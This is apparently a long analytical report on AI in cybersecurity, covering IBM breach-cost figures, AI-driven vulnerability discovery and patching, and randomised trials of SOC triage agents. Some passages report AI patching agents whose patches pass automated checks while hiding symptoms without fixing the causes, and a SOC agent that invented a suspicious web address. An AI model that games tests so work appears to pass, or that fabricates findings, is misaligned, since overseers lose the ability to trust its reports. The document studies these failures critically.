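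The cost gap between users and non-users has barely changed in dollars and has shrunk slightly as a share of what non-users pay, from 34% to 33%. The gap in time has shrunk by almost a fifth. This counts against the theory that AI saves money mainly by saving time, because a smaller lead in time should have brought a smaller saving. It doesn't refute the theory, since each day of a breach may have become more expensive. The overall average cost of a breach rose by 12% to a record $4.99 million, even though more organisations were using AI and automation extensively.

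IBM's descriptions of the gap have become looser. Its press release for the 2025 edition limited the saving to organisations using AI and automation "extensively" (IBM, 2025). A year later, IBM (2026) attributed almost $2 million to companies that "reported using AI and automation in security operations", which would include companies that made only limited use of them. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article that ends with links to the company's security products, describes AI and automation as "delivering" the saving.

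Interpretations of the figure vary outside IBM. ComplexDiscovery's *AI in cybersecurity moves from promise to proof* (2026), published when the white paper came out, presents the $1.9 million as part of that proof. ComplexDiscovery's later article on the 2026 edition gives a better interpretation, calling the same gap a correlation and pointing out that the study does not control for the maturity of security programmes.

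SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends the saving to boards as a concrete figure to set against the cost of tools and staff. To make that comparison, a board would also need to know how likely a breach is. For a hypothetical company with a one in ten chance each year of a breach like those in the study, the expected saving would be $193,000 a year before paying for the AI, even if AI did save $1.93 million per breach. IBM studies only organisations that have had a breach, so its figures cannot show whether AI makes one less likely. If it does, the expected saving would be more than $193,000.

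### Breaches of AI systems and unapproved tools

Attackers can also break into AI itself. In the 2025 edition, 13% of organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications. Breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the overall average. The most common cause was a compromised app, plug-in or other connected component.

IBM emphasised that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, which limit who can use a system and what they can do with it. On its own this proves little, because organisations whose AI nobody attacked may have lacked them just as often. The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. In it, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls. Of all the organisations in the study, 40% said they applied access controls to AI models and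 data, and the other 60% did not. This is consistent with weak controls making a breach more likely, though some of that 60% may have had no AI systems to protect.

By 2026, 21% of organisations reported a breach of this kind. The most expensive type was model inversion, which averaged $6.07 million. In these attacks, an attacker queries a model repeatedly to reconstruct the private data it was trained on. Breaches through connected applications and plug-ins, one of the two most common types, averaged $4.37 million, less than an ordinary breach. These averages come from about 126 organisations divided among several types of attack, so the ranking could easily change with the next sample.

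"Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, for example when an analyst pastes customer records into a public chatbot. IBM's 2025 report has two quite different figures for what it adds to the cost of a breach:

- **$200,000.** Breaches with a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million, about this much more than the average breach.
- **$670,000.** Organisations with a high level of shadow AI had breaches costing $4.74 million, against $4.07 million for those with little or none.

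IBM listed the larger one among its key findings. Both are differences between groups and have the same weakness as the $1.9 million figure, since an employer that doesn't notice unapproved chatbots may well overlook other things too.

In the 2026 edition, the share of organisations reporting a shadow AI incident more than doubled, from 20% to 43%. Employees were probably using more unapproved tools, but organisations may also have become better at finding them. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by a US law firm, puts the average cost of a shadow AI breach at $5.39 million, $400,000 above the overall average.

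IBM's claim that AI-driven attacks rose by 56% needs more caution. In the 2025 report, attackers used AI in 16% of *all* breaches. The 2026 figure, one in four, covers only *malicious* breaches, which exclude human error and technical failures. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) puts malicious attacks at 55% of breaches that year. A quarter of 55% is about 14% of all breaches, slightly less than the year before. Unless IBM described one of the two shares loosely, its figures show no increase.

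### Disputes over what a breach costs

Published criticism of the Ponemon studies has focused on a different number, the average cost per record. The cybersecurity research firm Cyentia argues in *Exaggeration per record* that losses are so uneven that this average misrepresents a typical breach, even within the range of sizes that Ponemon studies, and even more so outside that range. IBM advises against using the average to estimate the cost of breaches with millions of records.

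A few very large losses could also distort the $1.9 million figure. The group without AI or automation in 2025 had about 168 organisations. If five of them had each lost $20 million more, the group's average would have risen by about $0.6 million. IBM's comparison uses averages, which are much more sensitive to such extremes than medians, the costs of the middle organisation in each group.

In an older dispute over where the cost data should come from, the telecoms company Verizon criticised the Ponemon Institute's average in its annual breach report and made its own estimate from 191 insurance claims. Ponemon replied that Verizon had relied on a secondary source, while its own researchers collected costs directly from companies and examined hundreds of cost categories in each.

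Both sides had a point. A claim records money that a company asked its insurer to pay, so it involves less guesswork than an interview, but it leaves out losses that the policy does not cover, which can include lost customers. Ponemon tries to count those losses but has to estimate them. The argument was about the cost of breaches in general, and neither side's figures show how much of it AI can save. Insurers may be better able to find out, because they could compare claims from the same companies before and after those companies adopted AI tools.

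## How AI finds and fixes weaknesses in software and systems

IBM's savings figures apply only after a breach has happened. Defenders can also prevent breaches by removing vulnerabilities before an attacker uses them. To do this, they search for a flaw, confirm that it is real, rank it against other problems, write a patch, test it, have a person review it, and release it. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

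AI has made the first step, finding flaws, much faster, but the later steps still depend heavily on people. By November 2026, maintainers had thousands of reports of AI-found flaws with no known patch.

### Searching websites, designs and code

In its case study in the white paper, Accenture describes using AI to search for weaknesses. An employee needed about 15 minutes to check one of the company's websites for common problems. Accenture's AI tool, Agent Oliver, has two parts. The first visits each site and flags breaches of company rules, such as a login page that asks only for a password. The second uses several AI agents to test web applications. They map the application, check its settings, probe it for weaknesses and write up the results with suggested fixes.

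The World Economic Forum reports that Accenture has used the tool on more than 100,000 sites, at under a minute each, and that this cut manual effort by 93%. That percentage is 14 minutes saved out of 15 for each site. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 sites would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work. At one minute each, they take about 1,670 hours.

The 93% saving therefore measures only speed, and a minute of the tool's running time counts the same as a minute of an employee's work. It leaves out the time people spend checking the tool's warnings and fixing what it finds. The case study also has no figures for missed flaws or false reports, and a tool that spent a minute on each site and found nothing would have saved the same 93%. Still, Accenture could never have checked all these sites by hand, so even a mediocre scan is probably an improvement.

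Rubrik looks for weaknesses earlier, while developers are still designing and writing a product. It says its three agents achieve three times the coverage of manual reviews in half the time, but the case study doesn't specify whether "coverage" means more products or more kinds of risk per product. The evidence the second agent provides is more persuasive than these numbers. When it decides whether developers have fixed a risk, it attaches the relevant code so a person can check the decision.

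Google's Big Sleep agent searches finished code for unknown flaws. Google uses it on its own products and on open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and improve. Google reports that it now detects flaws sooner but gives no figure for how many it misses.

To measure how many flaws AI misses, researchers need code with flaws they already know about. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up such a test in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past ones, in real open-source programs. Seven teams' systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. This is the combined total for all seven systems, so someone running only one shouldn't expect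 to find 86%.

Not all of this was due to new AI. In *SoK*, a study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried an older technique called fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It did well on programs written in C, finding 30 of 40 flaws, and badly on those in Java, finding 4 of 23, partly because the Java programs expected inputs in stricter formats. Six of the seven teams found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers credit language models for most of that advantage. A model can read the code, work out what input format the program expects and write an input that fits.

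Many failures in the final had little to do with how intelligent the systems were. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the systems. Another system ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using fairly basic methods would have finished in the top three if it had just kept running.

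### From hundreds of findings to tens of thousands

Models improved quickly after the contest. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code. On 7 April the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it was withholding from the public. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, Anthropic counted 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its partners had found over ten thousand serious ones in their own software. By 2 November the open-source total was 37,966, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

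These totals also depend on how much code Anthropic scanned, so they exaggerate how much the models improved. Firefox is a better comparison. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference between versions only two releases apart is hard to explain by effort alone.

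Other AI systems besides Anthropic's models also do this work. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists from DARPA's contest had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. Their systems are open source and much cheaper to run. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the runner-up, warned that companies might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get only trivial bugs. Trail of Bits has a competing tool, but anyone who pays by usage to search a large codebase does face that risk.

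The white paper's account of how many flaws AI can find was out of date almost immediately, and executives who relied on it would have underestimated how many they were about to hear about. The Outlook survey closed on 1 October 2025, and Anthropic's 37,966 candidates all date from November 2025 or later. The survey's list of uses for AI in security had no separate option for finding flaws in code. The white paper came out four weeks after Glasswing began. Its Google case study mentions more than 100 critical issues fixed since the launch of the company's patching agent, while Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

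### Confirming and ranking the findings

A flaw reported by a model is unconfirmed until someone reproduces it. In a small test during DARPA's contest, the organisers gave the systems 13 warnings from conventional code scanners, eight real and five false, and asked which were which. Two systems that judged the whole set got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by calling every warning real.

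Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to check its models' findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This high rate covers only a sixth of the candidates, and the rate for the rest may be lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also uses a generous definition of "confirmed", which includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers will not fix. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after an open-source project and may leave a flaw alone because, for example, the program rarely reaches the faulty code.

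Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, has had a much worse experience. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that he received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May, but only one low-severity flaw remained after hours of checking. By early November Anthropic had sent curl another 45 reports, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that had been published, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

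So only six of the 25 reports with a verdict (24%) were real vulnerabilities, compared with the security firms' 94%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a firm can confirm a bug that a maintainer doesn't consider a security problem. Serious vulnerabilities may also be unusually hard to find in curl. One project doesn't disprove a rate based on thousands of findings, but it shows that the rate is a poor guide to what a particular maintainer will receive.

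Models also overrate the severity of flaws, which makes their ratings less useful for deciding what to fix first. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and only 62% kept such a rating. In a VulnCheck analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The right order for fixing flaws also depends on who uses the software. A flaw in a program that handles payments matters more than the same flaw in a test system that outsiders can't reach. The insurer AXIS Capital uses AI to rank its flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much that would hurt the business. The white paper adds that AI can spot several minor flaws that together make a major breach possible. Both ideas are sensible, but neither is supported by measurements.

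Threat intelligence, the work of finding out what attackers are doing, also helps with ranking, and the white paper has several case studies on it. The chatbot behind KPMG's 25% efficiency gain answers analysts' questions about how attacks are connected and who might be behind them. Check Point, a security vendor, built a system called Universe that takes harmful programs apart, lists the traces they leave and searches for those traces elsewhere. By Check Point's own measurement, an investigation that took about three weeks by hand now takes about an hour.

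If three weeks means 120 working hours, Check Point cut the time by more than 99%, a much larger gain than KPMG's. The companies probably measured different things. Check Point timed a single investigation, while KPMG's figure seems to cover all of its team's work, much of which a chatbot cannot speed up. Neither company published how often the AI's conclusions were right.

### Writing patches that work

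In DARPA's final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Anthropic says serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch, but real-world patches have to wait for busy people to read the report and agree on a solution, and the contest had no such delays.

DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists, or a correct verdict on a warning. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what one user would pay, because the seven systems repeated each other's work, but it gives a better idea of the price of a repair than $152 does.

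Repairing a flaw can be much harder than demonstrating it. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) points out that the contest's flaws often involved several files and required understanding how the project was organised. A system can automatically check that the patched program still builds, no longer crashes on the input that used to crash it, and passes the project's existing tests, but a bad patch can pass all three checks.

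Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts found that 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong, compared with 16% and 21% for the top two teams in the final.

Some patches hid a symptom without fixing its cause. For instance, an agent might cap the number of repetitions when a program could get stuck in an endless loop. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. Another patch removed a line that released memory, so the program would use more and more of it. Users might find some of these repairs worse than the original flaw.

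Both agents used Claude models from 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But better models do not remove the weakness in the checks, because a test catches only the kind of mistake that someone wrote it to catch. One agent's patches cost about $120 in language model fees, and reviewing them took a person-week. If writing patches keeps getting cheaper, review will account for nearly all of the cost.

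Google's CodeMender agent writes patches for software flaws, and human researchers review every patch before Google submits it to a project. The agent has fixed more than 100 critical issues this way, some of them in V8, the complex component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Google doesn't disclose how many patches its reviewers rejected, which would be the best evidence of whether the agent could work with less supervision.

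### The queue for maintainers

Anthropic's figures for open-source software show where the process of fixing flaws stalls. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's numbers of reports and patches for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
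| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers released 532 patches in those five and a half months. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong, some flaws aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic probably misses patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

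Checking is also a bottleneck. Nearly 33,000 candidates had not reached any maintainer by November. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can request for their own code, but maintainers have to sort through the results themselves. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Its November count of reports sent directly was 3,225, after it removed withdrawn findings and many duplicates among its own reports. Some maintainers therefore probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

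Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports in confidence, but anyone can read about the flaws before they are fixed.

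Critics see the low number of patches as a sign that Anthropic oversold the project. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for it. The details of most findings are still secret, but Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details.

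Anthropic counts 629 findings for which a patch exists, out of 5,087 reported to maintainers, which is a low share. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. His comparison is too harsh because it counts only fixes marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and divides by every candidate, including the many that no maintainer has heard about.

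Garrity has also tracked 442 entries that credit Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that these flaws were not especially dangerous. But we would also expect few to be exploited if defenders had found and patched them first, so the number is weak evidence.

Flaws get fixed faster when the finder owns the code. Mozilla patched all 271 of its Firefox vulnerabilities, and companies using Anthropic's commercial scanner fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These organizations have paid staff and don't need to persuade a stranger that a report is worth reading. Careful checking before reporting seems to help too. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, claims that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, each of which it verified first. That figure comes from a seller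 and covers 15 projects, but it is consistent with curl's complaints.

Anthropic has since promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for AI use, which can help sort reports and draft patches, but they don't pay volunteers for their time. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers process reports, addresses the shortage more directly.

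### Releasing and installing the fix

A finished patch can still fail to reach users. Developers usually make changes on a project's main branch, the working copy of its code, while most people run a version released earlier. Someone has to copy the fix into each older version the project still supports. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research into cases where nobody did. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find but are now easy for both attackers and maintainers to find. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises a related argument that releases should be faster because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

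The 629 patches Anthropic counts are fixes that projects have made available. The company doesn't know how many users have installed them and warns that a patch may not be widely installed. This is a small problem for a web browser that updates itself, but installation can be the hardest part of fixing a weakness for factories, hospitals and power companies. They run old or heavily customised equipment and often struggle to test a patch on it, if they can patch it at all.

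The systems from DARPA's contest could help here, since their builders had to develop ways of checking that a patch works. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that infrastructure organisations spend the most time asking about this. Few have gone beyond asking. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them, and its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed red tape, unfamiliarity with the tools and confidence in existing security staff. The most successful project so far is in health care, where Trail of Bits works with the US health department on flaws in medical devices. Hospitals and their suppliers take part directly, and the project has fixed many vulnerabilities.

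## How AI sorts alerts and helps respond to attacks

Attackers will always find some unfixed weaknesses, so organisations also need to detect and stop break-ins. This is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), where AI already does much of the routine work. In one randomised trial, AI helped analysts find several times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly by sparing them from reviewing harmless ones. AI is less reliable at concluding that an alert is harmless, and the agents that researchers have tested leave repairs unfinished after a break-in.

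### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a laptop at a university connects to an internet address, and the traffic matches a pattern known from malicious software. A detector, which is a program that compares traffic with such patterns, raises an alert. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe how analysts at one university would handle it:

1. They check the outside address against services that track malicious ones.
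2. They search the central store of security records for the internal machine that contacted it.
3. They find out which device was using that machine's network address at the time, because the network reassigns addresses.
4. They look up the device's owner.
5. They decide whether the event was harmless, then close the alert with a written report or escalate it to someone more senior.

Each lookup depends on the one before and often happens in a different system with its own login. Two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts and found that copying values between browser tabs took much of the time, while deciding what the evidence meant took only a small part.

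If the alert is real, a more experienced analyst works out how the attacker got in and what else they reached. The team then contains the threat, for example by disconnecting the laptop or cancelling the owner's password. Finally, it removes whatever the attacker left behind and writes a report.

*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for splitting triage among several AI agents, cites industry estimates that 40% to 45% of alerts are false and academic research that puts the share near 99%. Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions of a false alert. A rule that looks for network scans is working correctly when it flags an administrator's routine scan, but people may disagree about whether that alert is false.

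Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing one about a real attack can leave the attacker undisturbed, because often nobody looks at a closed alert again.

### What older machine learning and language models each do

Older machine learning is mostly used at the start, to decide what deserves an alert and how urgent it is. One approach is anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey drawing on 119 sources, cites two systems that use a method called the isolation forest. The method picks a feature at random, such as the number of files a person downloaded, splits the records at a random value, and repeats this until every record is on its own. The fewer splits it takes to isolate a record, the more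 unusual that record is. The record of someone who downloaded 40,000 files at three in the morning will be isolated after a few splits, while a typical employee's record takes many more.

This method needs no past examples, so it can catch new kinds of attack. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and the person with 40,000 files may just be backing up a laptop.

The other common approach is classification. People label thousands of examples as malicious or harmless, and the program learns to sort new ones. This approach works well when new attacks resemble old ones.

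Both approaches produce a score or a label, but neither can look up missing information, such as who owns the laptop. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main limit of earlier systems, which process evidence in a fixed way and cannot choose what else to retrieve when that evidence is inconclusive. An agent built on a language model can write a database query and use the result to choose the next one.

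Language models can also turn an analyst's question into a query, draft an incident summary, or convert a published description of an attack into a rule for detecting it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts such rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. *Precision* is the share of a system's findings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of what it should have found that it actually found.

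Many security operations centres (SOCs) combine older and newer tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's file analysis system, Assemblyline, runs more than 50 analysis services and can handle millions of files a day. Since 2024 it has also used AI to summarise the findings for analysts.

### Accuracy figures without a false alarm rate

Two of the case studies in the World Economic Forum's white paper give an accuracy figure. Dubai's browser tool RZAM identifies malicious sites with "more than 95% accuracy", and Aramco reports "a 99% accuracy rate" in anticipating threats. These numbers are hard to interpret without the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags.

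Imagine that people visit a million web pages and one in a thousand is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious pages and 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Detects 95%, false alarm rate 5% | Detects 99%, false alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 950 | 990 |
| False warnings | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 1.9% | 9.0% |

Even the better detector is wrong in ten out of eleven warnings, because harmless pages are so common that a small share of them outnumbers all the malicious ones. A tool that detects 95% of malicious pages would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its warnings to be correct. A tool that never warned anyone would classify 99.9% of the pages correctly while detecting none of the malicious ones.

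The case study doesn't give RZAM's false alarm rate, which may be very low. It also doesn't specify whether 95% is the share of malicious pages detected, of warnings that are correct, or of all pages classified correctly. Aramco's 99% is even vaguer because the company doesn't define what it counted as anticipating a threat.

The harm from false warnings depends on how the warnings are used. People would soon get annoyed and remove a browser tool that blocked 49,950 harmless pages. In a SOC, the 99% detector could be very useful despite its 9% precision, because analysts would check 10,980 items instead of a million and still find 990 of the 1,000 threats.

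### What the companies in the white paper report

Santander uses a language model at the detection stage to look for persuasion techniques in phishing emails, such as reciprocity, where the sender offers a favour so that the reader feels obliged to return it. Other parts of the system look for imitations of well-known brands. The idea is sound because an attacker can easily buy a new web address but still has to persuade someone to click. However, honest advertisers and impatient managers use the same techniques, and Santander gives no false alarm rate.

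The bank reports that detection improved by "at least 10%", which could mean several things. If its old filter caught 80 of every 100 phishing emails, the new one might catch 88 (10% more), 90 (ten percentage points more) or 82 (10% fewer missed).

ING uses machine learning to rank alerts that confidential data may be leaving the bank in an email attachment or a web upload. One model groups similar attachments, and another estimates which alerts are likely to be real leaks. The system has processed 5 million alerts, so it works at scale, but that figure doesn't measure how well it ranks them. A reported 20% increase in "analyst precision" is more relevant. The term presumably means the share of alerts pursued by analysts that turn out to be real, and the increase could be, for example, from 10% to 12% or from 10% to 30%.

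Allianz uses AI to gather evidence about alerts. For each alert, its system generates hypotheses about the cause, identifies which records would support or rule out each one, and fetches only those records from the device. It then refines the hypotheses and fetches more records if necessary. Allianz says it does this because collecting everything from its 350,000 devices would be impossible.

Allianz's figures for data volume are inconsistent. At 10 gigabytes per second from each device, the low end of its range, the total would be about 300,000 petabytes a day, but the case study gives 15. Fifteen petabytes a day is about 43 gigabytes per device, which is far more plausible, so the per-second figure is probably a mistake. Allianz's argument still holds, because 15 petabytes a day would be far too much to collect. But if records are fetched only on demand, an intruder may already have deleted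 them from the device, whereas a copy stored elsewhere would still exist. Allianz reports faster responses but doesn't say how much faster.

IBM's system, ATOM, covers more of the process. It investigates and scores alerts for the clients whose security IBM monitors, and people oversee the results and handle escalations. IBM reports that ATOM handles about 95% of daily investigations, cuts investigation time by 37% and automates more than 850 hours of analysts' work a month.

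Those 850 hours equal the work of five or six full-time analysts, a little more than the roughly 730 hours a month needed to keep one desk staffed around the clock. For a global monitoring business, this is a much smaller saving than "95% of investigations" suggests. Many of the automated investigations may have been quick for a person to finish, or IBM may count only part of the time saved.

At Standard Chartered, AI merges duplicate alerts, ranks the rest, drafts case summaries and closes some repetitive low-risk cases within set limits. The bank reports 25% to 35% less manual triage work. Petronas gave its analysts automatic summaries, suggested next steps and a tool that turns plain-language questions into queries. Within three months, response and resolution times fell by 30% to 40%, and new analysts became productive in half the time.

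These gains are believable because they come from the copying and searching that take up so much of a shift. But neither company describes a comparison group, and average times can fall because the mix of alerts has changed. If a new detector adds hundreds of trivial incidents that take a minute each, the average falls even though nobody works faster. IBM also says that detection improved and that ATOM identified more than 6,700 high-risk activities in a sample of alerts, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison. None of the three companies reports how many real attacks its system wrongly closed.

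### Microsoft's randomised trials

IBM's breach cost study could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of being a well-run organisation. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random, and Microsoft has run several on its own products.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial in which half of the participants had access to Microsoft's security assistant. The participants came from outside the company and worked on four tasks in a test environment, including summarising an incident and analysing a script. Novice analysts were 26% faster and 44% more accurate with the assistant, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Experienced analysts were 22% faster but only 7% more accurate, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft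 Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*, though Microsoft reported that their incident summaries contained 49% more facts. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models behind them are nearly three years old.

A later trial tested an AI agent that sorts emails which employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to classify 25 emails each. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Chance put the analysts in one of three groups:

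- 52 had no AI and received the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had marked malicious at the top.
- 59 received the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Bono calculated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI if they never opened emails the agent had marked harmless. The product works this way, but analysts in the trial read all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the effect of skipping the "harmless" ones afterwards. Skipping accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17%.

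Skipping matters so much because only 11 of the 93 emails in the set Bono drew from were malicious, so someone who reads them all opens about 8.5 emails for each malicious one. With a perfect filter, they would open only the malicious ones. When analysts had to read everything, those with the agent took 50.5 seconds per email and those without it took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

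The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. The agent did classify all 93 emails correctly, but its precision and recall were both closer to 80% in Microsoft's larger internal tests. At 80%, the gain would still be large, at about five times, or three times if a fifth of the reported emails were malicious.

The evidence on protection is less clear. Bono estimates that analysts using an agent that is right 80% of the time would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out that the agent lets more attacks through. The agent clearly reduced false alarms, which analysts without it raised on 35% of the harmless emails.

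Bono also changed some of the agent's verdicts to see how people would react to mistakes. When the agent wrongly marked a malicious email as harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. When it wrongly marked a harmless email as malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

Bono concludes that analysts might as well skip the emails the agent marks harmless, because checking them adds little. Analysts could instead classify a sample of those emails without seeing the agent's verdict. That would preserve their independent judgement and show how often the agent is wrong.

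In its marketing, Microsoft (2026) calls the trials of this agent "independent" and cites the 77% improvement in accuracy that Bono found. That figure also assumes an agent that is always right, and the improvement falls to 48% with one that is right 80% of the time. Microsoft also says the agent saves a US hospital network more than 200 analyst hours a month, which is slightly more than one full-time job.

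### Fourteen months inside a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied for 14 months at the university SOC whether analysts would keep using a tool in their daily work, which trials with 25 emails cannot show. They built an agent that carries out the lookups in the example above and drafts the closing report. It runs on the university's own hardware and can read data but not change anything. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study.

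Six analysts used the tool on 108 alerts between the end of April and the end of July 2026, and they trusted the evidence it gathered more than its conclusions. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases and kept its recommended action in 69%.

Most of the disagreement arose because the agent was too cautious. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That might be alarming on a company network, but students do it routinely. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any system the agent could search.

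The agent also made outright mistakes. In one case, an alert mentioned a malware sample as background reading, and the agent reported the sample as though it were on the user's machine. In another, the agent invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst learned it was invented only by asking where it had come from.

For the first four weeks, analysts used the agent for just 1.4% of their alerts. They didn't want to rely on its written descriptions of search results, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Use rose soon afterwards and reached 48% in the last four weeks. The analysts clearly valued being able to check a claim quickly, but the screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also improved the report layout during this period.

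The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. One analyst closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. The second took a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine alert but within the range for a complex one. The study had no control group, and analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, so the evidence that it saved some time is reasonable but the amount is uncertain.

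### How many attacks AI agents miss

In a working security operations centre, nobody knows for every alert whether it is part of an attack, so missed attacks are hard to count. Researchers can count them by replaying a recorded attack. Tsegai and colleagues at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University did this with 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They tested five common ways of organising an AI agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The five designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

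Searches that returned nothing caused many of the misses. One design, which uses each search result to plan the next query, dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned something, but 99% when none did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that there was no attack.

Asking the model to reconsider its answers led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

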